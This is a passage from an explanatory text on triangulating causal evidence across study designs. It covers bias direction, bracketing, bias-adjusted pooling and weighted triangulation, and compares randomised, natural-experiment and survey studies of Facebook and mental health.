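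Researchers can easily invoke possible biases, like differences in target, after an unwelcome result. Gutierrez and colleagues mention the related trick of analysing several negative controls and reporting only the one that fits. Treur and colleagues therefore want researchers to register their expectations publicly before the analysis. Gutierrez and colleagues agree that this would help in principle, but think nobody has properly studied its advantages and drawbacks for triangulation.

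Researchers who collect published studies often score each one for quality and discard those with low scores. Several speakers objected to this practice at a workshop for the US Environmental Protection Agency, recorded in the National Academies' *Triangulation in Environmental Epidemiology for EPA Human Health Assessments* (2022). The epidemiologist Neil Pearce pointed out that case-control studies, which start from people who already have a disease, always score lower than cohort studies. He preferred to list the possible biases for each question, then judge the likelihood, size and direction of each one in every study. With this approach, a flawed study can be useful if its bias runs in the opposite direction from the biases in the other studies.

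### Breastfeeding and body weight

Lawlor and colleagues applied their criteria to whether breastfeeding lowers a child's later BMI. They began with a review of cohort studies covering up to 355,301 people, in which breastfed children had a lower BMI. Most of the studies had not adjusted for the mother's BMI and social position, so Lawlor and colleagues expected them to exaggerate any benefit. The association was weaker in the studies that did adjust for them.

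Both the contrast between British and poorer-country cohorts and the Belarus trial of breastfeeding promotion, described earlier, pointed to confounding. The trial's programme might have encouraged mothers to adopt healthier habits in general, but that bias would have made breastfeeding look better than it is, so it can't explain why the trial showed no benefit.

Researchers used household pests as a negative control in a cohort from south-west England. Breastfeeding can't affect whether a home has pests, so any link between the two must come from confounding or some other bias. Based on what they knew about the confounders, the researchers predicted that breastfed children would live in homes with more mice and fewer pigeons, and they found both patterns. Breastfeeding's link with fewer pigeons was about as strong as its link with less obesity. This shows that confounding in this cohort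 was large enough to produce the obesity result, but it doesn't show that confounding did produce it.

Comparisons between siblings were too imprecise to be evidence for or against a meaningful effect on BMI. The results from the other designs all suggested no such effect, and Lawlor and colleagues concluded that there probably isn't one.

### Alcohol and dementia

Researchers have no long trial of alcohol's effect on dementia. A full answer would require a trial that assigned drinking habits to young people and followed them into old age. Gutierrez and colleagues instead list three kinds of evidence and the expected biases of each, summarised in this table.

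| Approach | Result | Main biases and expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cohorts with adjustment (meta-analysis, 73,330 people) | Lowest dementia risk at no to low intake (up to 12.5 g of alcohol a day) | Income, occupation, health habits and earlier drinking, often not adjusted for, exaggerate any protection. Many analyses also ignore deaths that occur before dementia can develop. |
| Twins, Sweden | No significant difference between abstainers and people drinking 1–5 g or 6–12 g a day | Errors in recording dementia and drinking weaken any effect. Few pairs of twins differ in their drinking, so the estimates are imprecise. |
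| Twins, Finland | Lowest risk at up to 5 g a day | As for Sweden |
| Gene variants, first study | Risk of Alzheimer's disease rises steadily with drinking | The variants may affect dementia in other ways, in an unknown direction. |
| Gene variants, second study | No effect on the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but earlier onset with more drinking | The same problem, or selective survival, or chance |

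A standard American drink contains about 14 g of alcohol, so all the apparent benefits occur at less than one drink a day. Confounding should also exaggerate any benefit in the cohort studies. The genetic studies, which should avoid most of that confounding, show either harm or no effect on risk. One of the genetic teams looked for a dip in risk among light drinkers and didn't find one, although such analyses have limited statistical power.

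The twin studies don't settle whether light drinking helps prevent dementia. Twins share their family background and some or all of their genes, so the Finnish result is harder to explain by upbringing. The Swedish result could mean that light drinking does nothing, or that errors in the records hid a small benefit. This evidence gives little reason to take up drinking to prevent dementia, but very light drinking may still have a small benefit.

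### Comparing results and choosing the next study

To judge whether two results disagree, researchers should look at the difference between them, not at whether their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose two independent studies of the chatbot notice estimate reductions in harm of 3.6 and 2.0 points, each with a standard error of 0.5. Their 95% intervals, 2.6 to 4.6 and 1.0 to 3.0, overlap. But the difference of 1.6 points has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.71$ and an interval of about 0.2 to 3.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. García Meixide and Ríos Insua add that analyses sharing some of the same data tend to have similar random errors. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two errors, the standard error of the difference would fall to 0.32, and even a gap of 0.7 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

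If a disagreement is real, the next study should be one that would give different results under different explanations. Light drinkers' lower rate of dementia has at least three possible explanations. Light drinking may protect the brain, light drinkers may be better off in other ways, or the drinkers most likely to develop dementia may have died before the studies began. Another large cohort of 70-year-olds would probably find the same pattern under all three. A cohort recruited at 45 would help with selective survival, because few drinkers would have died by then. To address confounding, Gutierrez and colleagues suggest combining health records, which usually have good data on illnesses, with surveys, which usually have better data on social conditions.

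The most informative study may not be feasible. In the work on pregnant women's blood glucose and birthweight discussed earlier, the trial result was doubtful because nobody had monitored glucose in the control group. A new trial could monitor both groups, but Lawlor and colleagues think one is unlikely except in select groups, because doctors now diagnose diabetes in pregnancy at lower glucose levels and have effective treatments. They therefore ask for sibling comparisons and for cohort studies in populations with different confounding.

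### Bracketing

If one design can only overstate an effect and another can only understate it, the truth lies between them. Let $\theta$ be the true effect, and let $\psi_{\text{high}}$ and $\psi_{\text{low}}$ be the results the two designs would give with unlimited samples. Then

$$\psi_{\text{low}} \le \theta \le \psi_{\text{high}}$$

Suppose users who switched on the chatbot notice had 3.6 points less harm than those who left it off, with a standard error of 0.1. Cautious people chose the notice, so this estimate should be too high. In a smaller randomised experiment, the reduction was 1.6 points, with a standard error of 0.5. Many people in the comparison group heard about the notice from someone they live with, so this estimate should be too low. If there are no other important biases, the true reduction is between 1.6 and 3.6 points. Allowing about two standard errors at each end for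 random error widens the range to 0.6 to 3.8 points.

The experiment alone shows that the notice does some good, because it underestimates the effect and its estimate is still clearly above zero. The observational study adds an upper limit on the effect, which could be enough for a decision, for instance if the company would redesign the app only for a reduction of at least 5 points.

Bracketing works only if the direction of each bias is judged correctly. A bias that inflated both results would move the whole range upwards, possibly past the truth. If the design that should overstate the effect gives a clearly smaller result than the design that should understate it, at least one judgement is wrong or the designs estimate different effects. This happened in the blood pressure studies, and Lawlor and colleagues attributed it to the length of exposure. Errors in the twin studies' records would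 bias both protective and harmful effects towards zero, so those studies can give a lower limit on the size of an effect only if something else establishes its direction.

Sometimes the directions can be derived mathematically. In the earlier example of the translated notice, the difference-in-differences estimate was a reduction of 2 points. Danish harm started 1 point above Norwegian harm, and the method assumes that this gap would have persisted without the notice. But gaps often shrink on their own. Suppose that in the Norwegian data, when a district has an unusually high rate of harm, half the excess disappears by the next quarter. An analyst who adjusts for the starting level would then expect half the gap to close without the notice, and would estimate a reduction of 1.5 points.

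If the gap would have persisted, 1.5 is too low, and if half of it would have disappeared, 2 is too high. The true value lies between 1.5 and 2 if the gap would have persisted or shrunk by up to half. García Meixide and Ríos Insua credit Ding and Li (2019) with establishing the general result and its conditions. If Denmark had started with less harm than Norway, the method that gave the lower estimate would have given the higher one.

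### Why plain pooling misleads

The usual way to combine estimates is to weight each one by the inverse of its squared standard error. For the self-selected users and the experiment, the weights are $1/0.1^2 = 100$ and $1/0.5^2 = 4$, and the pooled reduction is 3.5 points with a standard error of 0.1. The larger study gets almost all the weight even though it is confounded.

Precision weights can mislead even when every estimate is unbiased. García Meixide and Ríos Insua imagine two equally common groups of patients, for whom a treatment has effects of 0 and 2. The average effect in the population is therefore 1. Researchers happen to have measured the first group much more precisely, so the variances (squared standard errors) of the two estimates are 0.01 and 1. The pooled result should be about

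$$0.9901 \times 0 + 0.0099 \times 2 = 0.02$$

Someone who read this as the average effect would conclude that the treatment is nearly useless, although it works well for half the patients. Weighting each group by its share of the population would give the correct average effect. When two designs estimate different effects, as they do here, the weights have to be chosen to fit the question.

Researchers can sometimes convert one target into another before pooling. Gutierrez and colleagues give the example of LDL cholesterol and heart disease. In trials lasting around five years, a given reduction in LDL has roughly 40% of the effect it has in genetic studies, which reflect a lifetime of lower cholesterol. This ratio is fairly stable, so researchers could in principle put the two kinds of result on the same scale and combine them.

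### Adjusting for bias before pooling

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, describe a way to pool studies without pretending that they are unbiased. Researchers first define the target question and an idealised version of each study. Assessors then compare the real study with the ideal one and list its internal biases, which come from flaws in the study, and its external biases, which come from answering a somewhat different question. For each bias they give a likely size and a range. In the simplest version, where biases add to the result, a study with estimate $y$, standard error $s$, expected total bias $m$ and uncertainty about that bias $t$ (as a standard deviation) contributes

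$$\text{corrected estimate} = y - m, \qquad \text{weight} = \frac{1}{s^2 + t^2}$$

Suppose the assessors think that self-selection raised the estimate of 3.6 by 1 point, give or take 1, and that spillover lowered the experiment's estimate of 1.6 by 0.4 points, give or take 0.2. The corrected estimates are 2.6 and 2.0. Their weights are $1/(0.1^2 + 1^2) = 0.99$ and $1/(0.5^2 + 0.2^2) = 3.45$, so the experiment now has 78% of the total weight. The pooled reduction is 2.1 points, with a standard error of 0.47. This is much less precise than the 3.5 from plain pooling, but it better reflects what the company knows.

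The formula assumes that the assessors' judgements are about right and that errors in one correction are unrelated to errors in the other. Assessors with different judgements could get quite a different answer. If they were confident that self-selection had added 2 points, give or take 0.3, the pooled reduction would be 1.7. The method still requires judgement about bias, but other people can see the judgements and repeat the calculation with their own.

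### When only some of the designs are valid

Researchers who don't feel able to put numbers on the biases, but are willing to assume that at least one design is sound, can report the union of the confidence intervals. The union contains every value that is in any of the intervals. If each 95% interval is valid under its own design's assumptions, the union contains the true effect at least 95% of the time, because it includes the interval from the sound design. Here the union consists of the ranges 0.6 to 2.6 and 3.4 to 3.8. The gap between them follows from the assumption that at least one study is unbiased, which makes a true effect of 3 unlikely. If both studies are biased, as assumed in the bracketing argument, the true effect could well be 3, which the union excludes.

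A union can't become narrower than the distance between the designs' answers, however many people take part. García Meixide and Ríos Insua describe a stronger alternative for researchers who can put an upper limit on the size of every bias. If self-selection can't have moved one design's result by more than 2 points, the true effect is between 1.6 and 5.6. If spillover and other faults can't have moved the experiment's result by more than 0.5, it is between 1.1 and 2.1. If both limits are right, and ignoring random error, the true effect is between 1.6 and 2.1. If the researchers had set the self-selection limit at 1 point, the ranges would not have overlapped, and at least one limit would have to be wrong.

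The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's method of *evidence factors* addresses the narrower question of whether there is any effect. It combines tests that rest on different assumptions about how people came to receive the treatment. In the earlier example of an optional notice, a server fault meant that an arbitrary half of the users got no email about it. The company can test whether the emailed half came to less harm, though any other advice in the email can bias this comparison. Within each half, it can also compare users who switched the notice on with those who left it off, though differences in how cautious users are can bias the result. Neither source of bias affects the other test. Because the second test compares only people with the same email status, the luck of who got the email hardly affects it, so the two tests are nearly independent.

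Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the notice affected nobody. Fisher's method is one standard way to combine two independent p-values:

$$p = p_1 p_2 \,(1 - \ln p_1 p_2)$$

If two tests give p-values of 0.06 and 0.04, the combined p-value is 0.017, which is stronger evidence than either alone, provided both tests are free of bias. If the email comparison gave 0.8 and the comparison by choice gave 0.0001, the combined p-value would be 0.0008, but caution could explain the entire result.

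A more careful rule is to claim an effect only if every test is significant by itself. The chance of a false claim then stays within the usual 5% as long as at least one test is valid, although the company will miss more real effects. Neither pair of p-values meets this rule. The tests must also be of the same hypothesis, and here both test the hypothesis that the notice affects nobody.

### Weighting models by a test of their assumptions

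*Robust Weighted Triangulation of Causal Effects Under Model Uncertainty* (Bhattacharya, Ocelli and Westling, 2026) objects that evidence factors don't estimate the size of an effect, and that the required absence of shared bias is often hard to justify. It proposes a method that uses data to decide how much to trust each set of identifying assumptions.

The email can serve as a test of the model that adjusts for measured differences. Among users with the notice, those who switched it on without a reminder are probably more cautious than those who needed one. If the company has adjusted properly for caution, the email should no longer predict harm among users with the same setting and the same measured characteristics. If it still does, the adjustment has probably failed. Let $\beta_k$ be the strength of the association left over in the test of model $k$, and $\psi_k$ that model's estimate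 of the effect. The combined estimate is

$$\psi = \sum_k w_k \psi_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-(\beta_k/a)^2}}{\sum_j e^{-(\beta_j/a)^2}}$$

A model whose $\beta_k$ is near zero gets a large weight, and the weight falls quickly as $\beta_k$ moves away from zero, at a rate set by the constant $a$. Bhattacharya and colleagues set $a$ to $n^{-1/3}$ for a sample of $n$ people, which is 0.1 for 1,000 people. They prefer gradual weights to discarding models that fail, because choosing models and estimating effects with the same data makes the usual confidence intervals unreliable.

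They also prove a limit on the error. Suppose at least one model is correct and testable, $m$ models are wrong, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest absolute value of $\beta_k$ among the wrong ones. Apart from random error,

$$|\psi - \theta| \le \frac{\text{largest error of any model}}{1 + e^{(\varepsilon/a)^2}/m}$$

With $a = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and two wrong models, the denominator is about 28. If the worst model is off by 5 points, the combined estimate is off by at most 0.18. But the guarantee is weak when one of the wrong models nearly passes its test. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the denominator is only 1.6 and the error could be 3 points. The tests also rely on assumptions, including that the analyst knows roughly which variables come first and that opposing influences don't cancel out to leave a misleading zero. In simulations with 5,000 observations where these assumptions held,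 the 95% intervals contained the true effect 93% to 96% of the time.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also applied the method to data from the Framingham Heart Study to estimate how much above-average blood glucose raises the risk of coronary heart disease. One model adjusted for sex. A second, called a front-door model, assumed that glucose affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and estimated the effect through that path. The third used education as an instrument. The table gives their results in percentage points.

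| Model | Increase in risk (95% interval) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment for sex | 8.6 (4.8 to 11.5) | 0.45 |
| Path through blood pressure | 1.1 (0.6 to 1.6) | 0.55 |
| Education as instrument | −312 (−1,470 to 1,109) | about 0 |
| Weighted combination | 4.4 (2.6 to 6.2) | |

Ignoring the instrument was reasonable, because its estimate is impossible for a difference in risk. But the other two intervals don't overlap, so probably at most one of those models is right, and the combined estimate of 4.4 lies outside both intervals. The model with the largest weight is also implausible, because high glucose damages blood vessels in other ways than through blood pressure. Bhattacharya and colleagues had adjusted for only one confounder to make the choice of model difficult. When they added others, such as age, the adjustment model gained weight and its estimate fell to about 5 points. Someone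 using the method should probably look at the separate estimates first and be wary of an average that none of the models supports.

### Language models as assistants

Listing every study of a question, with its design and result, can take a team months. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence triangulator*, used large language models to extract causal findings from health papers across study designs. The system then computes two scores for how far the findings converge, according to Gupta and De (2026) in *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis*. Zhang and Oussalah, in *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models*, applied a similar approach to humanitarian reports. Their system records the direction and strength of each claimed effect and links the claim to its supporting text so that a person can check it. They tested the system on 100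 reports annotated by experts.

Some of the clearest figures on AI accuracy are for the simpler task of copying facts out of trial reports. *AI-driven evidence synthesis* describes a test of Claude 2, a model from 2023, on ten randomised trials. It extracted 58 kinds of item in 88 seconds per trial with 94.77% accuracy, or about one error in nineteen items, though accuracy in the weakest of six categories was only 78%. Current models are far more capable, but Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, still call automatic extraction from full trial reports a significant challenge. A wrong recruitment date is harmless, but a reversed effect could make two designs appear to agree.

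A score for convergence also has to account for bias. If ninety cohort studies with the same confounding find an effect and ten trials find none, counting papers will favour the cohort studies. A person or a model still has to identify which studies are likely to be wrong in the same way, and extraction accuracy doesn't measure how well they do this.

Software by Gupta and De of Tricon Infotech runs eleven statistical methods on one dataset and ranks possible causes by how many methods support them and how strongly. On their main artificial dataset, where they knew the right answers, the top five pairs of cause and outcome were all correct, as were 96% of the top ten. On some other datasets, a single well-chosen method did better. They present the ranking as a way to choose hypotheses for further study, which seems the right use for it. Several of the eleven methods measure only association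 or prediction, and a confounder missing from the dataset could bias all of them, so this isn't triangulation by Lawlor and colleagues' definition.

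## Facebook and mental health studied with three designs

Researchers have used all three designs to study whether Facebook harms its users' mental health, but most studies use the same one. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues mention a meta-analysis of 226 studies that correlated social media use with well-being. They found only seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for a week or more.

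### Paying people to leave

The largest of those experiments to focus on emotional well-being in the United States took place around the 2018 midterm elections. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited adults who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks for less than $102. They then offered $102 to a randomly chosen part of the group to deactivate, and nothing to the rest. Among the 1,639 people in the analysis, deactivation raised a well-being index by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.17). The index covers happiness, life satisfaction, depression, anxiety and similar feelings.

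The researchers also texted participants during the experiment to ask how they felt. Those answers showed improvements of only 0.01 to 0.06, none distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.12 for life satisfaction in the final survey. People paid to give up Facebook may remember the weeks without it as better than they were. But each of these estimates has a standard error of 0.04 or 0.05, so chance may explain much of the gap.

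Allcott and Gentzkow later led a much larger study with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They ran one trial on each platform before the 2020 presidential election. Meta put invitations at the top of users' feeds, and adults willing to deactivate their accounts for $25 a week could join. The researchers paid a randomly chosen 27% to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest for only the first week, so the trials measure the effect of five more weeks off the platform. In a survey that opened the day after the election, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

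An index of the three answers improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook (0.03 to 0.09) and by 0.041 for people who left Instagram (0.01 to 0.07). After the team adjusted for testing 61 outcomes, most of them political, the Instagram result did not meet the significance threshold they had registered in advance.

Participants know whether they have left Facebook, so those who think it is bad for people may report feeling better after leaving. Both groups in the 2020 trials had deactivated for at least a week, which should reduce this bias. However, even a small bias could produce effects of this size. Participants answered on a five-step scale from "never" to "all of the time", and the average improvement across both trials was equivalent to about 4 in every 100 people moving up one step.

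The trials could also make social media look less harmful than it is. Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on all apps combined. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and hardly reduced their total at all. So the trials mostly compare using Facebook or Instagram with using other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. In the 2018 trial, participants had reported using other social media less after leaving Facebook. Habits may have changed in the two years between the studies, or the 2018 reports may have been wrong, since people are bad at estimating their screen time and only the later study had phone records.

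The American magazine Reason (2025) interpreted the 2020 trials as little evidence of harm and noted that eight of the 27 authors worked at Meta. The academic authors took no pay and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. Selection of participants is probably a bigger concern, because fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and those willing to give up Instagram for $25 a week may lose less by leaving than other users would.

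### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used Facebook's early expansion as a natural experiment. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges in stages until September 2006, when it opened to the public. Only people with an email address from an admitted college could join, and by September 2005 about 85% of students at those colleges had a profile. The researchers combined the date Facebook reached each college with a national survey of student health from 2000 to 2008, which gave them 359,827 responses for their main analysis. They used difference-in-differences to compare changes in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges where access had stayed the same.

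Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.15). Most of the index covers symptoms of depression and other conditions, and the rest covers diagnosis and treatment of depression. The researchers estimate that this corresponds to a 2-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The survey didn't ask who used Facebook, so the result also includes any effect on students who never joined. If those students, about 15% of the total, had suffered all the harm, the effect on them would have been 0.085/0.15 = 0.57 standard deviations, which is implausibly large.

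The main threat to this result is that Facebook did not choose colleges at random. Selective colleges got it first, and their students already had worse mental health. The design removes that initial gap, but it would not remove a difference in trends. If pressure on students was growing faster at selective colleges, the estimate is too high. If their students' mental health was moving back towards the average, the estimate is too low.

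Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that the colleges were already diverging before Facebook arrived. When they allowed each group of colleges its own linear trend, the estimate fell only to 0.077. They also compared students who took the same survey at the same college but had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time because they entered college in different years. Students with longer exposure had worse mental health. This comparison doesn't require parallel trends across colleges, but it does require an assumption about how students change as they move through college.

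The blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) criticizes much of the survey research on this subject for "hopeless confounding", but counts the college study among the few whose designs may permit causal conclusions. It also notes that "social media" in that study means thefacebook, as the site was then called. The site had no news feed when it spread through the colleges, and less than a hundredth of Facebook's 2020 user base.

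### Hours of technology use among adolescents

Public worry centres mainly on younger people. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed three British and American datasets on adolescents, with 355,358 people surveyed between 2007 and 2016. Researchers can define technology use and well-being in many ways and adjust for many combinations of other variables. Orben and Przybylski therefore used specification curve analysis, in which they ran a very large range of these possible analyses and examined all the results together.

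They found that adolescents who used more technology had slightly lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. According to Cosmos' *Teen screen use as harmful as eating potatoes*, the association was 4.3 times as negative for being bullied and 2.7 times as negative for using marijuana. They concluded that the effects of technology use were too small to justify a change in policy. In *Improving Transparency*, a thesis chapter on the same analysis, Orben wrote that the effects were "probably too small".

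A percentage of variation is hard to compare with the results from the other designs, but the conversion is simple. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, and $\sqrt{0.004} = 0.063$. An adolescent whose technology use is one standard deviation higher would therefore have well-being at most 0.063 standard deviations lower. In the 2018 trial, deactivation cut Facebook use by about 60 minutes a day, or 1.59 standard deviations. The effect for each standard deviation of use was

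$$\frac{0.09}{1.59} = 0.057$$

In Orben and Przybylski's terms, that is $0.057^2$, or about 0.3% of the variation. So a result cited as evidence that technology hardly matters is about the same size as one cited as evidence that Facebook does harm. The results concern different technologies and age groups, so the match may be partly luck. But it suggests that some of the disagreement about the size of the effect comes from the units used to report it. If a quarter of a population is depressed and everyone's score gets worse by 0.06 standard deviations, about 2 more people per 100 will cross the threshold for depression.

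Specification curve analysis guards against selective reporting but not against unmeasured confounding. Family trouble could make adolescents both unhappy and keen to spend time online, and unhappiness itself could lead them to use more technology. Both would exaggerate the harm, while errors in reported hours would hide some of it. The breadth of the measure might also hide some harm. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert objected that the study treated an hour of daytime schoolwork the same as an hour of scrolling at ten at night.

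Researchers can address reverse causation by following the same adolescents over time and adjusting for their earlier mental health. They test whether heavy users in spring are more depressed by autumn than light users who were equally depressed in spring. After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* describes a disagreement between the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Candice Odgers about what such studies find. Haidt thinks heavy use raises the later risk of depression, especially for girls, through social comparison and other routes. Odgers argued in *Nature* in 2024 that when studies find associations over time, poor mental health predicts later use rather than the reverse.

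Even a good cohort study could overestimate or underestimate the harm from social media. A break-up during the summer could cause both depression and more free time for social media, which would make the estimate too high. If social media had already made a girl depressed by spring, adjusting for that depression would remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

Researchers could use the 2020 trials to check such methods by analysing the same people as if they had not been randomly assigned. Allcott and colleagues compared different users, adjusting for measured differences, and also compared the same users over time. Both methods gave estimates that were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. The participants were adults, but there is no obvious reason for the methods to work better with adolescents.

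### Comparing the results

In this table, a positive number means that mental health was worse with the technology than without it, or worse with more use of it. The intervals for the trials and the college study were calculated from published standard errors, p-values and interval widths.

| What the study compares | Sample and period | Outcome, self-reported | Harm in standard deviations (95% interval) | Main biases and expected direction |
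|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks with and without Facebook, randomised | 1,639 US adults, 2018 | Index of well-being | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.17) | Participants know their group, which probably exaggerates harm |
| Five more weeks with and without Facebook, randomised | 17,802 US adults, 2020 | Happiness, depression, anxiety | 0.060 (0.03 to 0.09) | The same, probably weaker because both groups deactivated |
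| Five more weeks with and without Instagram, randomised | 13,480 US adults, 2020 | Happiness, depression, anxiety | 0.041 (0.01 to 0.07) | The same |
| Colleges before and after Facebook arrived, natural experiment | 359,827 responses from US students, 2000–2008 | Symptoms, diagnosis, treatment | 0.085 (0.02 to 0.15) | Different trends at early and late colleges, direction unclear |
| More and less use of digital technology, controlled observational | 355,358 people in surveys of adolescents, UK and US, 2007–2016 | Several measures of well-being | At most 0.063 for each standard deviation of use | Confounding and reverse causation exaggerate harm, while errors in reported use hide it |

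All the estimates point towards harm and are below 0.1. The college estimate is about 40% larger than the one from the 2020 Facebook trial, but the difference of 0.025 has an interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.10, so it could easily be due to chance.

The three designs estimate different effects, though. The trials measure what happens when an adult leaves Facebook for a few weeks while friends stay. The college study measures what happens when Facebook reaches a whole community, and the surveys cover hours spent on any digital technology. If Facebook does harm by changing social life for everyone, its arrival should worsen mental health more than one person's leaving improves it. Braghieri and colleagues compared their effect on severe depression, 0.07, with the 2018 trial's effect on feeling depressed, 0.09. The similarity is consistent with most of the harm coming from a person's own use,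 but they advise caution because the studies differ in many ways. The 0.09 also has an interval of about 0.01 to 0.17, which does not rule out a large effect on the community.

The studies agree less than they seem to, because the effects appeared in different age groups. The college study found harm among young Facebook users, while the effect in the 2020 Facebook trial came mainly from people over 35. Perhaps young people's social lives had moved to other apps by then. The Instagram effect was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 (0.04 to 0.18). The team hadn't planned this analysis. They looked at four combinations of age and sex in each trial, and the p-value for these women was 0.002, or 0.016 after correcting for all eight groups. But a test of whether the four Instagram groups differed gave a p-value of 0.062, so a larger effect among young women is plausible but unconfirmed.

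For bias to explain all of these results, participants in the trials would have to say what they think the researchers expect, and mental health at selective colleges would have to have been getting worse for some other reason. These biases are unrelated, so a small real effect is more likely than two separate errors in the same direction. It is not overwhelmingly more likely, because even a small bias can produce a result that looks like a small effect. Even the best observational designs in Zurovac and colleagues' education data had errors with a standard deviation of 0.06.

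The surveys add little to this argument. Depressed adolescents may use more technology, which would inflate the surveys' estimate of harm. But that estimate is an upper limit on the true effect only if the surveys' overall bias exaggerates the harm, and the re-analysis of the 2020 trials is a good reason not to assume so.

### The dispute over adolescents

Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch hold that several lines of evidence converge on harm to adolescents. Since 2019, they have collected studies in a public review document with the psychologist Jean Twenge. The studies above can support a strong case for this view, because the experiments and a natural experiment agree on the direction of the effect and have different main biases. The trials probably understate the effect of social media, because participants left on their own for only a few weeks and spent most of the time they saved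 on other apps. In the college study, the harm grew with longer exposure and was greatest among the students most susceptible to mental illness. Students living off campus, who were more likely to miss social events, were also worse affected, as one would expect if students were comparing their lives with those of their peers. An early version of Facebook had these effects on people of college age, so a service that reaches younger people for years could do more harm.

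Critics including Odgers, Przybylski and the psychologist Christopher Ferguson dispute the size of the effect, the selection of studies, and the application of findings about adults to adolescents. Orben said in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* that knowing how long a teenager spends on digital devices would hardly help her predict their well-being. This is a fair point about prediction but a less persuasive argument about policy, because a weak influence on almost everyone can still cause many cases of depression.

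The average effect depends a good deal on which studies are included. The seven earlier experiments found by Allcott and colleagues have an average effect of 0.11, weighted by precision, nearly twice the effect in the 2020 Facebook trial. The largest effect, 0.47, came from a study of 140 people, and the smallest, 0.02, from a study of 151. Small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Allcott and colleagues also list 26 related experiments that did not meet their criteria, for example because the break from social media was too short, so a reviewer with other criteria could report a different average.

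The sceptics' best objection is that results from adults may not apply to adolescents. None of the trials or natural experiments in the table studied schoolchildren, so the table's only evidence on them comes from the design most exposed to confounding. Adolescents may be more vulnerable than adults, as Haidt thinks, but the adult results can't show whether they are. The same objection therefore applies to anyone who cites the small effects in adults as reassurance about 13-year-olds.

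Much of the disagreement is also about which claim is being tested. There is fairly good evidence that Facebook made adults feel slightly worse on average. Haidt makes the much larger claim that social media is a major cause of the decline in adolescents' mental health since the early 2010s. Braghieri and colleagues calculated that Facebook's arrival could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among American college students between 2000 and 2019, or 3 of 12 percentage points. Haidt's supporters can argue that this is a large share for one early website, while sceptics can point to the three quarters left unexplained. For the calculation, Braghieri and colleagues assumed that use stayed steady after 2005, that the effect never changed, and that harm doesn't build up over time, though their own finding about longer exposure casts doubt on the last assumption.

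The 2020 trials can't settle the larger claim either. Distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, and the effect of leaving Instagram in that age group was about 17% as large. Allcott and colleagues warn that the 17% is not an estimate of how much of the worsening Instagram caused, because one person leaving for five weeks is very different from a whole country adopting it over fifteen years.

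The argument has continued despite more data. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025), replying to an essay by Sigaud and colleagues, objected that too much of the discussion rests on overconfident claims from Netflix, Substack and popular books. Governments have started to act anyway, and Australia's minimum age of 16 for accounts on major social media platforms took effect in December 2025.

That law creates a kind of natural experiment missing from the existing evidence, because it removes accounts from adolescents and most of their friends at the same time. Researchers can compare changes among Australian 14-year-olds with changes in similar countries that have no such law, although anything else that changed in Australia in 2026 could bias the result. They can also use regression discontinuity to compare Australians just under and just over 16. That comparison would miss much of any effect on the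 community, because 15- and 16-year-olds share classrooms and friends. It could also miss the effect on individuals if many 15-year-olds evade the rule, so researchers would need to measure how much time each group spends on the platforms.

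## When agreement between designs misleads

Every study in the Facebook comparison measured mental health by asking people about it. If using Facebook makes people more willing to describe an ordinary low mood as depression, the trials, the college study and the surveys would all exaggerate the harm, and their results could still agree.

No comparison of the results could expose such an error, because the part that biases share cancels out, as mentioned earlier. García Meixide and Ríos Insua make this exact by adding the same constant $c$ to every bias. For two designs with the same target effect $\theta$ and biases $b_1$ and $b_2$, the difference between the results, apart from random error, is then

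$$(\theta + b_1 + c) - (\theta + b_2 + c) = b_1 - b_2$$

The constant drops out whatever its size and however many designs are compared. Comparing results can therefore reveal differences between the designs' biases, but never a bias that all the designs share. The table applies this to the chatbot notice, with invented results in percentage points.

| Design | Estimated reduction in harm | Bias if the true reduction is 2 | Bias if the notice does nothing |
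|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Natural experiment | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Controlled observational study | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.9 |

The estimates fit both cases equally well. To choose between them, someone has to ask how the biases could have arisen. Three unrelated faults would rarely produce errors as similar as 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, but one misleading survey question could easily do so. Agreement is therefore evidence for the assumptions that differ between the designs, and no evidence for the assumptions they share. (In the earlier calculation, a 10% chance of a shared bias was enough to lower a claim's probability from 96% to 88%.)

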